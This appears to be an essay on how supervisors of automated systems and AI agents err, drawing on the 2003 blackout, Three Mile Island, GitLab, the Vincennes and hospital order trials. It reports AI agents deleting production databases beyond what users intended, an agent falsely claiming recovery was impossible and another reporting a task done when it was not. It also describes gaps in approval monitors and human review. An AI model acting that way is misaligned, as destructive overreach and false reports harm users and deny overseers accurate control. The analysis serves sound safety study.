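Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. People outside the control room saw some of the trouble and telephoned. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility AEP reported that a line the two companies shared had briefly shut off. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it and did not follow up. When AEP called again at 15:19, an operator replied that he had received no alarms and so saw no problem. A minute later, AEP decided to treat some of its own correct readings as a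 "fluke" because FirstEnergy's outdated information had made its staff doubt them.

At 15:42 an operator finally told the support staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers". By 15:46, only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and it may already have been too late for that. The operators made an outdated-state error of omission. They cut off no demand because the grid had looked satisfactory when they last saw its state.

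Bad information was only part of the problem. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force also blamed poor tree trimming, weak planning and inadequate training, so working alarms might not have prevented the blackout. Most of FirstEnergy's system kept collecting valid measurements after the alarms failed, and the operators could have found the faults by searching their screens, but the system had no way to warn them that the alarms had failed. Twenty years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had recommended "if necessary even alarms on alarms" for operators who must notice rare events quickly. Friedrichsen's *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her recommendation to people who supervise AI agents.

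A second organisation, MISO, was supposed to monitor the region's grid. Its main tool was a state estimator, a program that combined measurements with a model of the network to work out what was happening on every line. Another program used the results to predict what would happen if one more line failed. At about 12:15 the estimator began to give bad results because its model still showed a line in service that was out. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, corrected the model, ran the estimator manually and got good results, then went to lunch without switching the trigger back on. This lapse left his colleagues with a tool that had stopped updating.

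Someone discovered this at about 14:40. A different line, Stuart-Atlanta, had been out since 14:02, and the estimator failed again because nobody had updated the model. At 15:09 an engineer suggested that this line was the problem, and a MISO operator replied, wrongly, that it was in service. The operator may have been relying on a reading from before the line went out, about an hour earlier. The engineer spent about 20 minutes trying to make the estimator work with the line treated as in service before anyone telephoned to check. The tools were fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to cascade.

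The third source, a command that takes effect late, was also present. Grid operators could relieve an overloaded line by ordering cuts in the power traded across it, but such orders usually took 30 to 60 minutes to work. At 15:35 AEP asked for a cut of 350 megawatts to protect the line it shared with FirstEnergy, not knowing that another line had failed three minutes before. The shared line shut down for good at 15:41, while the two organisations were still discussing the request. The investigators calculated that the cut would have made little difference, so this delay did not cause the blackout. It does show the weakness of the simple model, because each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines and the gap between failures shrank from 26 minutes to less than ten.

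### The valve light at Three Mile Island

A display can be up to date and still mislead people if it shows what someone ordered rather than what happened. Early on the morning of 28 March 1979, pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. A relief valve opened to let out steam, as designed. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open.

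A light in the control room showed whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal that opened it. The light went out when the signal stopped, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. It was still open, and cooling water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of the system's capacity.

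Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators cut this to less than 100 because a gauge showed the water level rising in one tank, and they had learned in training to avoid filling the system completely. If they had left the pumps running, the reactor core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

The operators had other evidence about the valve. Under the written procedures, a temperature of 200°F in the pipe below it was a sign that it was open, and the pipe reached 285°F. But the pipe was often close to 200°F because of a small leak, and the shift supervisor thought the extra heat was left over from the valve's brief opening. More than 100 alarms had gone off in the first minutes. The printer that recorded them fell over two hours behind, so anyone who took the printout as current would have been reading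 alarms from early in the accident.

The late printer fits the definition of a source of outdated state better than the valve light does. The operators' belief that the valve was closed had never been true, so it could not have become outdated. They inferred that the valve had closed from a light that showed only what it had been ordered to do. They also reduced the water on purpose and would have defended that decision at the time, so their main error was a misjudgment. The light still belongs here because a supervisor who assumes an order has been carried out has no reason to allow for delay. The command to close the valve took effect more than two hours late, and only because someone shut a second valve behind it.

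An AI agent's report that it has finished can mislead in much the same way as the valve light. *Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026) describes someone who asks an agent to keep the line breaks in a worksheet, both in the on-screen preview and the exported PDF. An hour later the agent reports that it is done but has fixed only the preview. The report is good evidence that the agent has stopped working but much weaker evidence that the PDF is right. If the person relies on it and sends out the PDF, the line breaks will still be missing.

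The comparison with Three Mile Island has limits. The light had one fixed meaning, which a better-informed operator could have learned, but an agent may report the same "done" after a thorough test or after no test. An agent can also report something false. After Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, it wrongly reported that recovery was impossible, as Yan and colleagues recount. However, the supervisor of a coding agent can usually open the changed files and check them, while nobody at Three Mile Island could go and look at the valve.

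An agent's displayed status can be out of date. Hapuarachchi and Edwards built a workspace for long-running agents and found that their own "working" label stayed on after an agent had finished. They advise designers to "treat status as a prompt, not a verdict", so that people use the label to decide where to look and read the agent's output to find out what happened.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

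In February 2026 an AI agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering and machine learning. The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, published a detailed account of the evening in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

He managed his systems with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases from a written description. Terraform keeps a list, called the state file, of everything it has built. The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list.

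Grigorev was using Claude Code on a new laptop to set up a second website. He had assumed that Terraform's state file, its list of existing systems, was in shared online storage, but it was on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began building them again. Grigorev saw far too many new items, stopped the agent, and told it to find and delete only the duplicates. While it did so, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of systems. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the new state file with the old one.

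| Event | What the state file listed | What Grigorev thought it listed |
|---|---|---|
| He starts work on the new laptop | Nothing | The course platform |
| He stops the agent from building more | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| The agent unpacks the archive | The course platform | The duplicates |
| The agent runs `terraform destroy` | The course platform, which Terraform deletes | The duplicates |

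The agent had proposed the last step, saying it was cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let the agent go ahead. The command also destroyed the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a hidden copy and restored the database about 24 hours later. One table had more than 1.9 million rows.

Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop that left the automation without a correct record of what was real. That explains the duplicates but not the loss of the database. While the correct state file was missing, `terraform destroy` could have removed only the duplicates. Once the agent replaced the state file with the correct record of the course platform, the command could delete the platform itself. Grigorev's understanding of the state file had been right shortly before the replacement. "I wasn't aware the state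 had been swapped," he said in an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

The case fits better as an outdated-state error than as a mode error, because the command was always an instruction to delete everything on the list, and only the list changed. It is still close to a mode error, since swapping the file changed what the command would delete. It was also a slip, because Grigorev meant to delete only the duplicates.

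Several misjudgments made the slip possible. The agent had advised him to keep the new website separate from the old systems, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He ran the agent with permission checks off. He also told it about the archive before confirming that the cleanup had finished. "I thought it was done. I could have checked," he told Rootly. He blames himself, but the agent also contributed by unpacking the archive over the current file when he had offered it for comparison. It is unknown whether the agent had registered what the new file contained.

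Grigorev's two accounts agree on the swap, and he published the first within days. The evidence is therefore better than for the Kiro outage, where nobody has published what the engineer meant to do. Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage. When he published his first account, he was reading every Terraform plan and running the commands himself.

### Returning to an agent that kept working

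Resuming interrupted work was slow even when nothing had changed. In a 2009 study of 10,000 recorded programming sessions, which Hapuarachchi and Edwards cite, programmers rarely started editing again within a minute. They usually searched through the code first to work out where they had left off. An agent makes this harder because it keeps working while its supervisor is away. She has to remember what she asked for and find out what has happened since.

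Developers interviewed for *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) said that they lose their grasp of a task between sessions and have to rebuild it, even when they work with agents. One asked an AI to explain code that the developer had just written. This may save time, but a supervisor who relies on such an explanation is again trusting a report, and she first has to realise that she needs the explanation. Passi and Singh (2026), who studied a biology laboratory that tests AI agents, point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a pause button is little help to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to stop it.

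None of this research measures how often people give an outdated command when they return. Hapuarachchi and Edwards have planned an experiment that could measure this but have not yet run it. Participants would return after a short break and again the next day to find that an agent had asked a question, left a fix incomplete or changed something unexpected. They would count as having resumed correctly only if they stated the original goal, explained what had changed and gave a suitable next instruction.

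Approval requests are a particular problem because they can wait for a long time. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested five harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools and to the person in charge, and found that four waited for an answer with no time limit. A request that agent B made on Friday afternoon could still be open on Monday morning and describe the database as it was on Friday.

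How long a request waits depends on how often the supervisor checks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who checks on agents intermittently, with the same chance of being available in every period. If that chance is one in ten each minute, a lone question is answered in the tenth minute on average, though some answers come at once and others take half an hour. With waits this uneven, if the average wait is *W* and a relevant change happens every *T* on average, the chance of a change before the answer is about *W*/(*W* + *T*). If changes come every ten minutes on average, about half of the answers would come too late with an average wait of ten minutes, and about 86 percent with an average wait of an hour.

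*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes an approval system that stores a snapshot of the agent's proposed action, including the objects it applies to, and carries out that same action once someone approves it. The supervisor gets the action she read about, but the snapshot doesn't stop the database from changing before she approves, and the agent may go on with other tasks while it waits. Agent B could ask to delete an empty table, fill that table during its next task, and then receive permission to delete it. An approval that holds only for the version of the table she saw would prevent the deletion.

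A request can also change after a person reads it but before they answer. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a harness that keeps a single slot for the "current request" can apply an answer to a request the person never saw. Suppose the engineer reads agent B's request to list some files and reaches for "approve". If, less than a second before she clicks, the agent withdraws that request and asks to delete the files instead, her approval applies to the deletion. A harness that gives each request its own identifier can reject the late answer.

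## Acting on the wrong target

An engineer can know the current state of her tables and still approve the deletion of the wrong one. This is a wrong-target error, and it often begins with what Norman calls a description error, an intention not specific enough to single out one object. It differs from the error of approving the deletion of the right table without knowing that it has filled up since she last looked.

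One person in Norman's collection of slips poured orange juice into an empty coffee cup instead of the empty glass beside it. Another meant to pour rice into a measuring cup but poured cooking oil, because both were in glass containers on the counter. A driver who had stopped the car meant to unbuckle the seat belt but unbuckled a watchband. Each time, the action was right, but the wrong object shared the features the person was probably using to identify the right one.

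Whether a description is specific enough depends on what else is within reach. "The glass container" works in a kitchen that has only one. Likewise, "the dark window with the cursor" was enough for the engineer when she supervised a single agent. Opening a second window made the error possible, although her skill and habits had not changed.

### What makes targets easy to confuse

| Source of confusion | How the engineer picks the wrong target |
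|---|---|
| Similar names | She tells agent A to empty "customers_1", the live table, when she means "customers_7", the test table |
| Identical windows | She types agent A's instruction into agent B's window |
| Adjacent controls | The "stop" buttons for agents A and B are next to each other, and she clicks the wrong one |
| Reused identifiers | Agent B's job 12 ends, the system gives the number 12 to a new job of agent C's, and she cancels "job 12" |

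Reused identifiers differ from the other sources because the engineer's description once identified the right job. "Job 12" now refers to a different job, so cancelling it is both an outdated-state error and a wrong-target error. Rechecking the number would not help her, because she has the number right.

### GitLab, 2017

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and discuss code. In January 2017 it kept the site's data on a main database server called db1.cluster.gitlab.com and a standby copy on db2.cluster.gitlab.com. Each name is 22 characters long, and they differ only in the third character.

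GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that the load on the database rose at about 19:00 UTC and that engineers needed several hours to control it. By about 23:00, the standby database had fallen so far behind that it could no longer catch up. To rebuild it, the engineers had to empty its data folder and copy everything from the main server.

An engineer emptied the folder on the standby, as intended, and started the copying program, which hung without a useful message. After several attempts, the program reported that the main server had too few connections available. The engineers therefore changed the database settings and restarted the database, but the program still hung.

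At about 23:30 an engineer suspected that the failed attempts had left files in the standby's folder, and decided to empty it again. This time he ran the command on the main server, "errantly thinking they were doing so on the secondary". According to the team's first incident note, which InfoQ (2017) quotes, he noticed after a second or two that he had used db1 instead of db2. He stopped the deletion, but only about 4.5 of roughly 300 gigabytes were left.

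The engineer clearly made a slip, since he recognized the action as unintended as soon as he saw where he had run the command. "The database server's data folder" described a folder on each of the two machines, and the engineers had just been working with both. The evidence is unusually good because the team wrote down what happened the same night.

Before the slip, the engineer misjudged the copying program, which was behaving normally by waiting silently for the main server to start sending data. A colleague who was absent that evening knew this, but GitLab's instructions did not explain it. Emptying the standby's folder a second time would have been unnecessary but harmless.

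The engineers had already emptied the standby, so after the slip neither server had a usable copy of the data. The daily backups had been failing because the backup program was the wrong version for the database, and the mail system had rejected the emails that should have warned the staff. GitLab recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer had happened to make for a test six hours earlier. The site was down for about 18 hours, and GitLab estimated that it permanently lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

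The postmortem describes a second case of acting on the wrong target. Part of the evening's load came from a background job that was deleting a GitLab employee's account and data. A troll had reported the employee for abuse, and someone had accidentally scheduled the account for removal. GitLab blamed the reporting system for making it too easy to overlook who had been reported.

GitLab decided against blocking dangerous commands. It focused instead on recovering from errors and on showing engineers more clearly which server they were using. For the latter, it planned to change the command prompt on every machine.

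### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing about 290 people. The ship was fighting small Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system automatically tracked aircraft and gave each one a track number. The captain, William Rogers, supervised both this highly automated system and the crew who interpreted its data, and he decided whether to fire.

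The ship's recordings show the airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor. But shortly before Rogers fired, his crew told him it was descending towards the ship and speeding up. Someone may have read another aircraft's data, because the airliner's first track number had been reassigned to a different plane.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs what happened to the numbers. The times are in UTC.

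| Time | What happened | Aircraft with number 4474 |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Vincennes detects the airliner and reports it to other ships as 4474 | Flight 655 |
| 06:48 | The frigate USS Sides reports the same aircraft as 4131; Vincennes' system adopts that number and drops 4474 | None |
| 06:51 | The British destroyer HMS Manchester reports a friendly strike aircraft, 100 to 120 miles away, as 4474 | The strike aircraft |
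| 06:52 | An operator on Vincennes selects 4474 for five seconds; the system drops the track 40 seconds later | The strike aircraft, then none |
| 06:54:05 | Rogers turns the firing key | None |

In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), who directed the US Navy's history command, writes that Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. The answer was true of the Navy jet to which the system had since reassigned the number. If this account is right, Rogers made a wrong-target error in asking his question, because he used a number that had identified the aircraft he meant six minutes earlier but no longer did.

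The investigators, however, found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 during the period, and concluded that no "track crossover problem" had occurred in the data link between ships. This is weaker evidence against Cox than it seems, because his account concerns the old number, 4474, and their own timeline shows that number passing to another aircraft.

The speeds offer some support for Cox. The strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots when the operator selected it, and Vincennes later reported its target's speed as 445 knots. The ship's own system had recorded the airliner at no more than about 385 knots. The match may be a coincidence. The ship also reported an altitude of 7,800 feet, and the investigators traced one crew member's memory of that figure to the airliner's own altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

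The timing counts against Cox's account. According to the investigators, Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away, at roughly 06:53:45. By their timeline, the system had dropped 4474 by about then, so an operator could hardly have kept reading the strike aircraft's altitude from it during the last 20 seconds before Rogers turned the key. Some crew members recalled a descent when the airliner was 20 to 25 miles away, which would fit his account better.

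A petty officer serving as tactical information coordinator started the false reports by announcing the descent over an internal voice circuit. The officer Rogers relied on for the air picture then repeated it to him as fact. General George Crist, who had ordered the investigation, noted that this officer had not checked his own display, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The investigators had other explanations for what the coordinator said. He may have read out only the range, which was falling, and his listeners may have taken it for altitude, or he may have confused range and altitude on his own display. Navy medical staff suggested that under stress he had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. The large screen in front of Rogers could not show altitude as it changed, so he depended on what he heard.

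None of these explanations satisfied Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In his endorsement, which the U.S. Department of Defense published with the report, he called the altitude error "by far the most puzzling mistake" and noted that the investigation had not reconciled it with the data. The track number was certainly reassigned, but no one has proved that this misled anyone on the ship.

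The evidence is better for another wrong-target error on Vincennes. An operator had selected the airliner as it took off and used a separate device to read the identification signals that aircraft transmit. The device covered a fixed area, which he had to move by hand to follow the selected aircraft. He left it in place for almost 90 seconds, so the device was still covering Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield, after the airliner had left. It picked up a military code, and he reported the airliner as a possible F-14 fighter. The investigators thought the signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, although nobody could verify its source.

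Rogers meant to shoot down the approaching aircraft, so firing the missiles was not a slip. He misjudged what the aircraft was, partly because his crew had attached another aircraft's signal to it. The engineer could make the same kind of error if she asked about "job 12", heard that it had failed, and deliberately stopped agent B, although the failed job was agent C's.

### Orders for the wrong patient

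Hospital records can help show how often people choose the wrong target, which accident reports cannot. Doctors and nurses enter millions of orders for drugs and tests on computers, which record every one. A clinician who has another patient's record open may choose the correct drug but order it for the wrong person.

The American physician Jason Adelman and his colleagues developed a way to count many of these errors automatically. Their retract-and-reorder measure counts orders that a clinician cancels within ten minutes and then enters for a different patient within the next ten. *Understanding and Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders*, their 2013 trial report, describes how they checked the measure by asking clinicians what had happened. Of 223 such events, 170 (76 percent) were orders for the wrong patient. They estimated that clinicians at four hospitals had placed 5,246 orders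 for the wrong patient in 2009, about 14 a day.

When a clinician corrects the target of an order and leaves the order itself alone, that is good evidence of a slip. But counting these corrections misses every error that nobody notices within ten minutes, and those are the ones most likely to reach a patient. The count also depends on clinicians catching their own errors, so a change that made them less attentive could lower it while making care more dangerous.

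Adelman and his colleagues then randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three versions of the ordering system. One group ordered as usual. The second saw a message showing the patient's identity and had to click to confirm it. The third had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before ordering. Over about 900,000 ordering sessions, the message reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 28 percent), and typing reduced them by 40 percent (29 to 50 percent).

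Typing probably worked better because a clinician can click "confirm" without reading the name, but can't type the details without finding out or remembering who the patient is. Even so, most of the errors remained. Someone who believes the right record is open may copy the details from the top of the screen.

In a second trial, published in 2019, Adelman and his colleagues tested whether people choose the wrong patient more often when they have several records open. They randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians at a New York health system to a limit of either one or four open records. The clinicians placed about 12 million orders in 4.5 million sessions.

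| Setting | Wrong-patient sessions per 100,000, one record | Wrong-patient sessions per 100,000, up to four |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90.7 | 88.0 |
| Emergency departments | 157.8 | 161.3 |
| Hospital wards | 185.6 | 185.1 |
| Outpatient clinics | 7.9 | 8.2 |

The limit of one record made no detectable difference to errors. The odds of an error were 3 percent higher under the limit (95 percent confidence interval, 10 percent lower to 20 percent higher). The place of work mattered far more. The error rate on the wards was more than 20 times the rate in the clinics.

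The comparison was weaker than it sounds, because clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66 percent of their sessions. If having several open raises the error rate by a fraction *x*, and the sessions are otherwise alike, the whole group's rate rises by only about 0.34*x*. The confidence interval allows a rise of about 11 percent, so *x* could be as high as 0.11/0.34, or about a third. The emergency departments provide a stronger test, because clinicians there had several records open in about two-thirds of their sessions. The two rates were still close.

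The trial suggests that limiting open windows may achieve little by itself for someone supervising several agents. A clinician with one record open still has to switch between patients' records, and could open the wrong one at each switch. The engineer would still have three agents if her software showed her only one at a time, and she might lose a useful reminder that there are two databases.

The comparison is loose, however. Unlike a patient's record, an agent keeps working and can interrupt its supervisor with a request while she is thinking about another agent. The trial did not vary how many patients a clinician was responsible for, so it does not show that supervising three agents is as safe as supervising one. A pharmacist or nurse may catch a wrong order before the patient receives the drug, but an agent may delete a table before its supervisor has finished reading what she typed.

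### When the agent completes the description

In Norman's examples, the same person forms the description and picks the object. When a supervisor instructs an agent in ordinary language, she provides the description and the agent picks the object it refers to.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked up the jobs on a shared group of computers, picked the one with the closest name, and tried to delete it, though it might have been the wrong job or even somebody else's. In another example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent deleted branches from the shared repository, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

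Who made the error depends on what the words could reasonably refer to.

| The engineer's instruction | What the agent does | Who erred |
|---|---|---|
| "Cancel job 41", when she meant job 14 | Cancels job 41 | The engineer, who made a slip |
| "Cancel my job", when she has two | Picks one without asking, and it is the wrong one | Both: her words were too loose, and the agent guessed |
| "Cancel my job", when she has one | Cancels a colleague's job with a similar name | The agent, because her words fitted only one job |
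| "Cancel whichever job looks stuck" | Cancels a slow but healthy job | The agent, in making a choice that she had left to it |

The second case is harder to classify. If a colleague said to the supervisor, "You told the agent to cancel the payroll job," she would deny having meant that, so the convention for mode errors would make it a slip. But a mode fixes what a command will do before anyone gives it, whereas this agent still had a choice after she gave the command and could have asked what she meant.

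The agent was also better placed to notice the problem because it had just looked at the list. The engineer may have forgotten her second job, or may never have known that a colleague's had a similar name. A person who saw two plausible matches and knew that cancelling could not be undone would normally ask which one the engineer meant. The agent therefore bears most of the responsibility for the wrong choice, even though a more exact instruction would have prevented it.

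Expecting supervisors to specify everything would be unreasonable. People speak loosely because it usually works, and an agent that asked what every noun referred to would save them little effort. An agent has the most reason to ask when several objects fit the description and the action is hard to reverse.

The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode may not catch a wrong guess. It receives the user's messages and the commands the agent tries to run, but not the results of earlier commands. If the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier has no way to check whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. Anthropic designed it to block such a command, but in a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, it let 17 percent through. The sample is small and covers more than wrong targets. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the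 classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, "Clean up the PR" refers to a proposed code change but does not authorise an agent to overwrite the shared history.

Sometimes a supervisor names the right target and the agent still acts on a different one. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* describes how the startup PocketOS asked an agent to fix a minor problem in its staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent deleted the production database and its backups. On this account, a more exact description of the target would have done little good.

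### The database reset of July 2026

In late July 2026, Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a personal website that a developer had let it work on. The developer described the incident on Reddit. According to an extract in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer had just decided to try Claude Code, and it took "10 mins".

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on the post, gives the technical details. The developer connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure by itself. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in Prisma, a program that manages database structures. One of the command's options takes the address of a "shadow" database, but the agent supplied the address of the live one.

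A shadow database is a scratch copy in which Prisma replays past changes to work out what the structure should be. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma wipes it at the start of every run without asking. The command therefore reset all 22 tables, deleting nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with users and reviews. Two tables disappeared entirely because the old record of changes that Prisma replayed did not include them. The agent then stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

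Neither Antipov nor the AI Incident Database gives the exact wording of the developer's instruction, but neither account suggests that the developer chose a shadow database or described one vaguely. The agent filled in the address, so the wrong-target error was the agent's. The developer's earlier misjudgment was giving the agent unrestricted access to live data, a decision the developer would presumably have defended until just before the loss.

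Antipov writes that the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one. It may instead have known which database it was naming but misunderstood what the option would do. The command's name sounds like a harmless comparison. The agent's admission of blame does not show which mistake it made.

Madden argues that disasters like this are failures of the tool, not the agent. He leads the team that develops Prisma and was promoting a new version without shadow databases, so he had a commercial reason to blame the old design, but he is right that it made the error easy. The live database and the disposable one had the same kind of address and differed only in which field the address went into. Prisma's documentation warned users not to put the same address in both fields, but the program erased whatever database it was given. Madden also describes a case in which a settings file pointed to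 a live database and an agent's request to change one field ended with the loss of 87 tables.

A person could just as easily have pasted the address into the wrong field, which would have been an ordinary description error. But here the agent chose the target in the middle of its work, so the developer who lost the data had no chance to look at the address and recognise it.

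## Approving out of habit and forgetting a step

An approval request gives the supervisor a chance to catch a wrong target before the agent acts. Suppose agent B requests approval to delete the live customer table, and the table's name is on the screen. The engineer has already approved forty harmless requests that morning, and she approves this one without reading it.

This is a capture error, and Norman's theory explains how it develops. "Read the request, then decide" and "approve the request" both begin with a box appearing, the engineer turning to it, and her finger moving to a key. Each harmless request strengthens the shorter sequence, because pressing "approve" gets the agent moving again and nothing bad follows. Reading has no visible benefit when the requests are harmless, since she would have approved them anyway. Eventually the box alone is enough to trigger the key press. Stopping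 herself would take deliberate attention, but the only sign that she should stop is in the request she hasn't read.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the person overseeing an agent is usually also its user, who wants the work finished. This adds to the problem of habitual approval, because approving a request moves the work along at once, while reading it causes a delay. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one practitioner said that approval prompts defeated the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

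### Anthropic's approval figures

Anthropic published the most extensive data on such approvals in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. Users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented. The company inferred that many users were approving individual commands by reflex.

Anthropic also reported an experiment in which it hired 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode's automated check on the same commands.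 It published the totals and the figures for the two kinds of disagreement between tester and check, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers added little to the check. They blocked only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The share of dangerous commands the testers blocked also fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate did not change with session length.

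Anthropic also had a language model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions, the agent did something at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database without an explicit request from the user. The figure for auto mode was 2.4 percent. But users chose their own modes, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Both percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often such harm occurs in ordinary use.

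### What the figures can support

Claude Code users' 97 percent approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one request in a hundred should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. Someone who refused 3 percent at random without reading any prompts would approve 97 percent and miss nearly all the dangerous requests. A high approval rate therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

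The comparison with plans helps a little, because it shows that users do not agree to everything an agent proposes. But people reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another approach or thinking of something to add. These reasons seldom apply to a command that lists files.

The experiment is much better evidence, because every tester saw a command they should have refused. With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6 percent is only about two percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether they behaved as they would have at work. The files were not theirs, and they could correctly assume that nothing in a study environment would do real harm. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82 percent of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The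 testers therefore probably caught fewer dangerous commands than they would have on their own production systems, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful.

Anthropic was also arguing for a product change that lets its agents work longer without stopping. That is a reason to want the experiment repeated independently, but the gap between 14 and 89 percent is too wide to dismiss on those grounds. The 89 percent may overstate how well the check works, because the commands were "clearly dangerous". In an earlier test by the company, the check missed a larger share of real overreaching actions.

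The fall from 17 to 5 percent is the most relevant result for capture errors, since a habit should grow stronger with repetition. But a habit formed during the session can explain at most those 12 percentage points, because about 83 percent of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have brought the habit from other work or approved for some other reason. Anthropic also does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

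### Three explanations for a missed command

A tester who approved the dangerous command may have meant to read it but pressed the key out of habit. She may have read it without realising what it would do, or she may have decided that prompts in this setting were not worth reading. Only the habitual key press is a slip. Misunderstanding the command is a mistake, and skipping the prompts is a deliberate policy.

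*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that people approve unsafe requests because they lack the information to judge them. In the study, 80 volunteers each approved or refused 12 requests. Half were unsafe, so participants saw no long run of harmless requests that could form a habit. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

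The researchers gave each group of 20 people a different amount of information.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
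| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. The benefit of rearranging the same facts is less certain. After adjustment, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The result applies only loosely to Anthropic's testers, because many of the unsafe requests were dangerous only given earlier steps, while the testers' commands were clearly dangerous by themselves.

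Some prompts are impossible to judge from their text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and file systems and found that uninformative prompts had contributed to 31 of them. In one such prompt, the agent asked to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and even a supervisor who reads the prompt carefully can't tell from it what that code does.

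The argument that people skip reading requests deliberately, to save effort, starts from how long reading takes. Suppose an engineer takes 20 seconds to read a request, one request in 2,000 is dangerous, and she recognises half of the dangerous ones she reads. She would spend 20 × 2,000 ÷ 0.5 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, reading for each dangerous request she caught. That time would be wasted on agent A's invented records but could be well spent on agent B's production database. A tester with nothing at stake gained almost nothing by catching the command.

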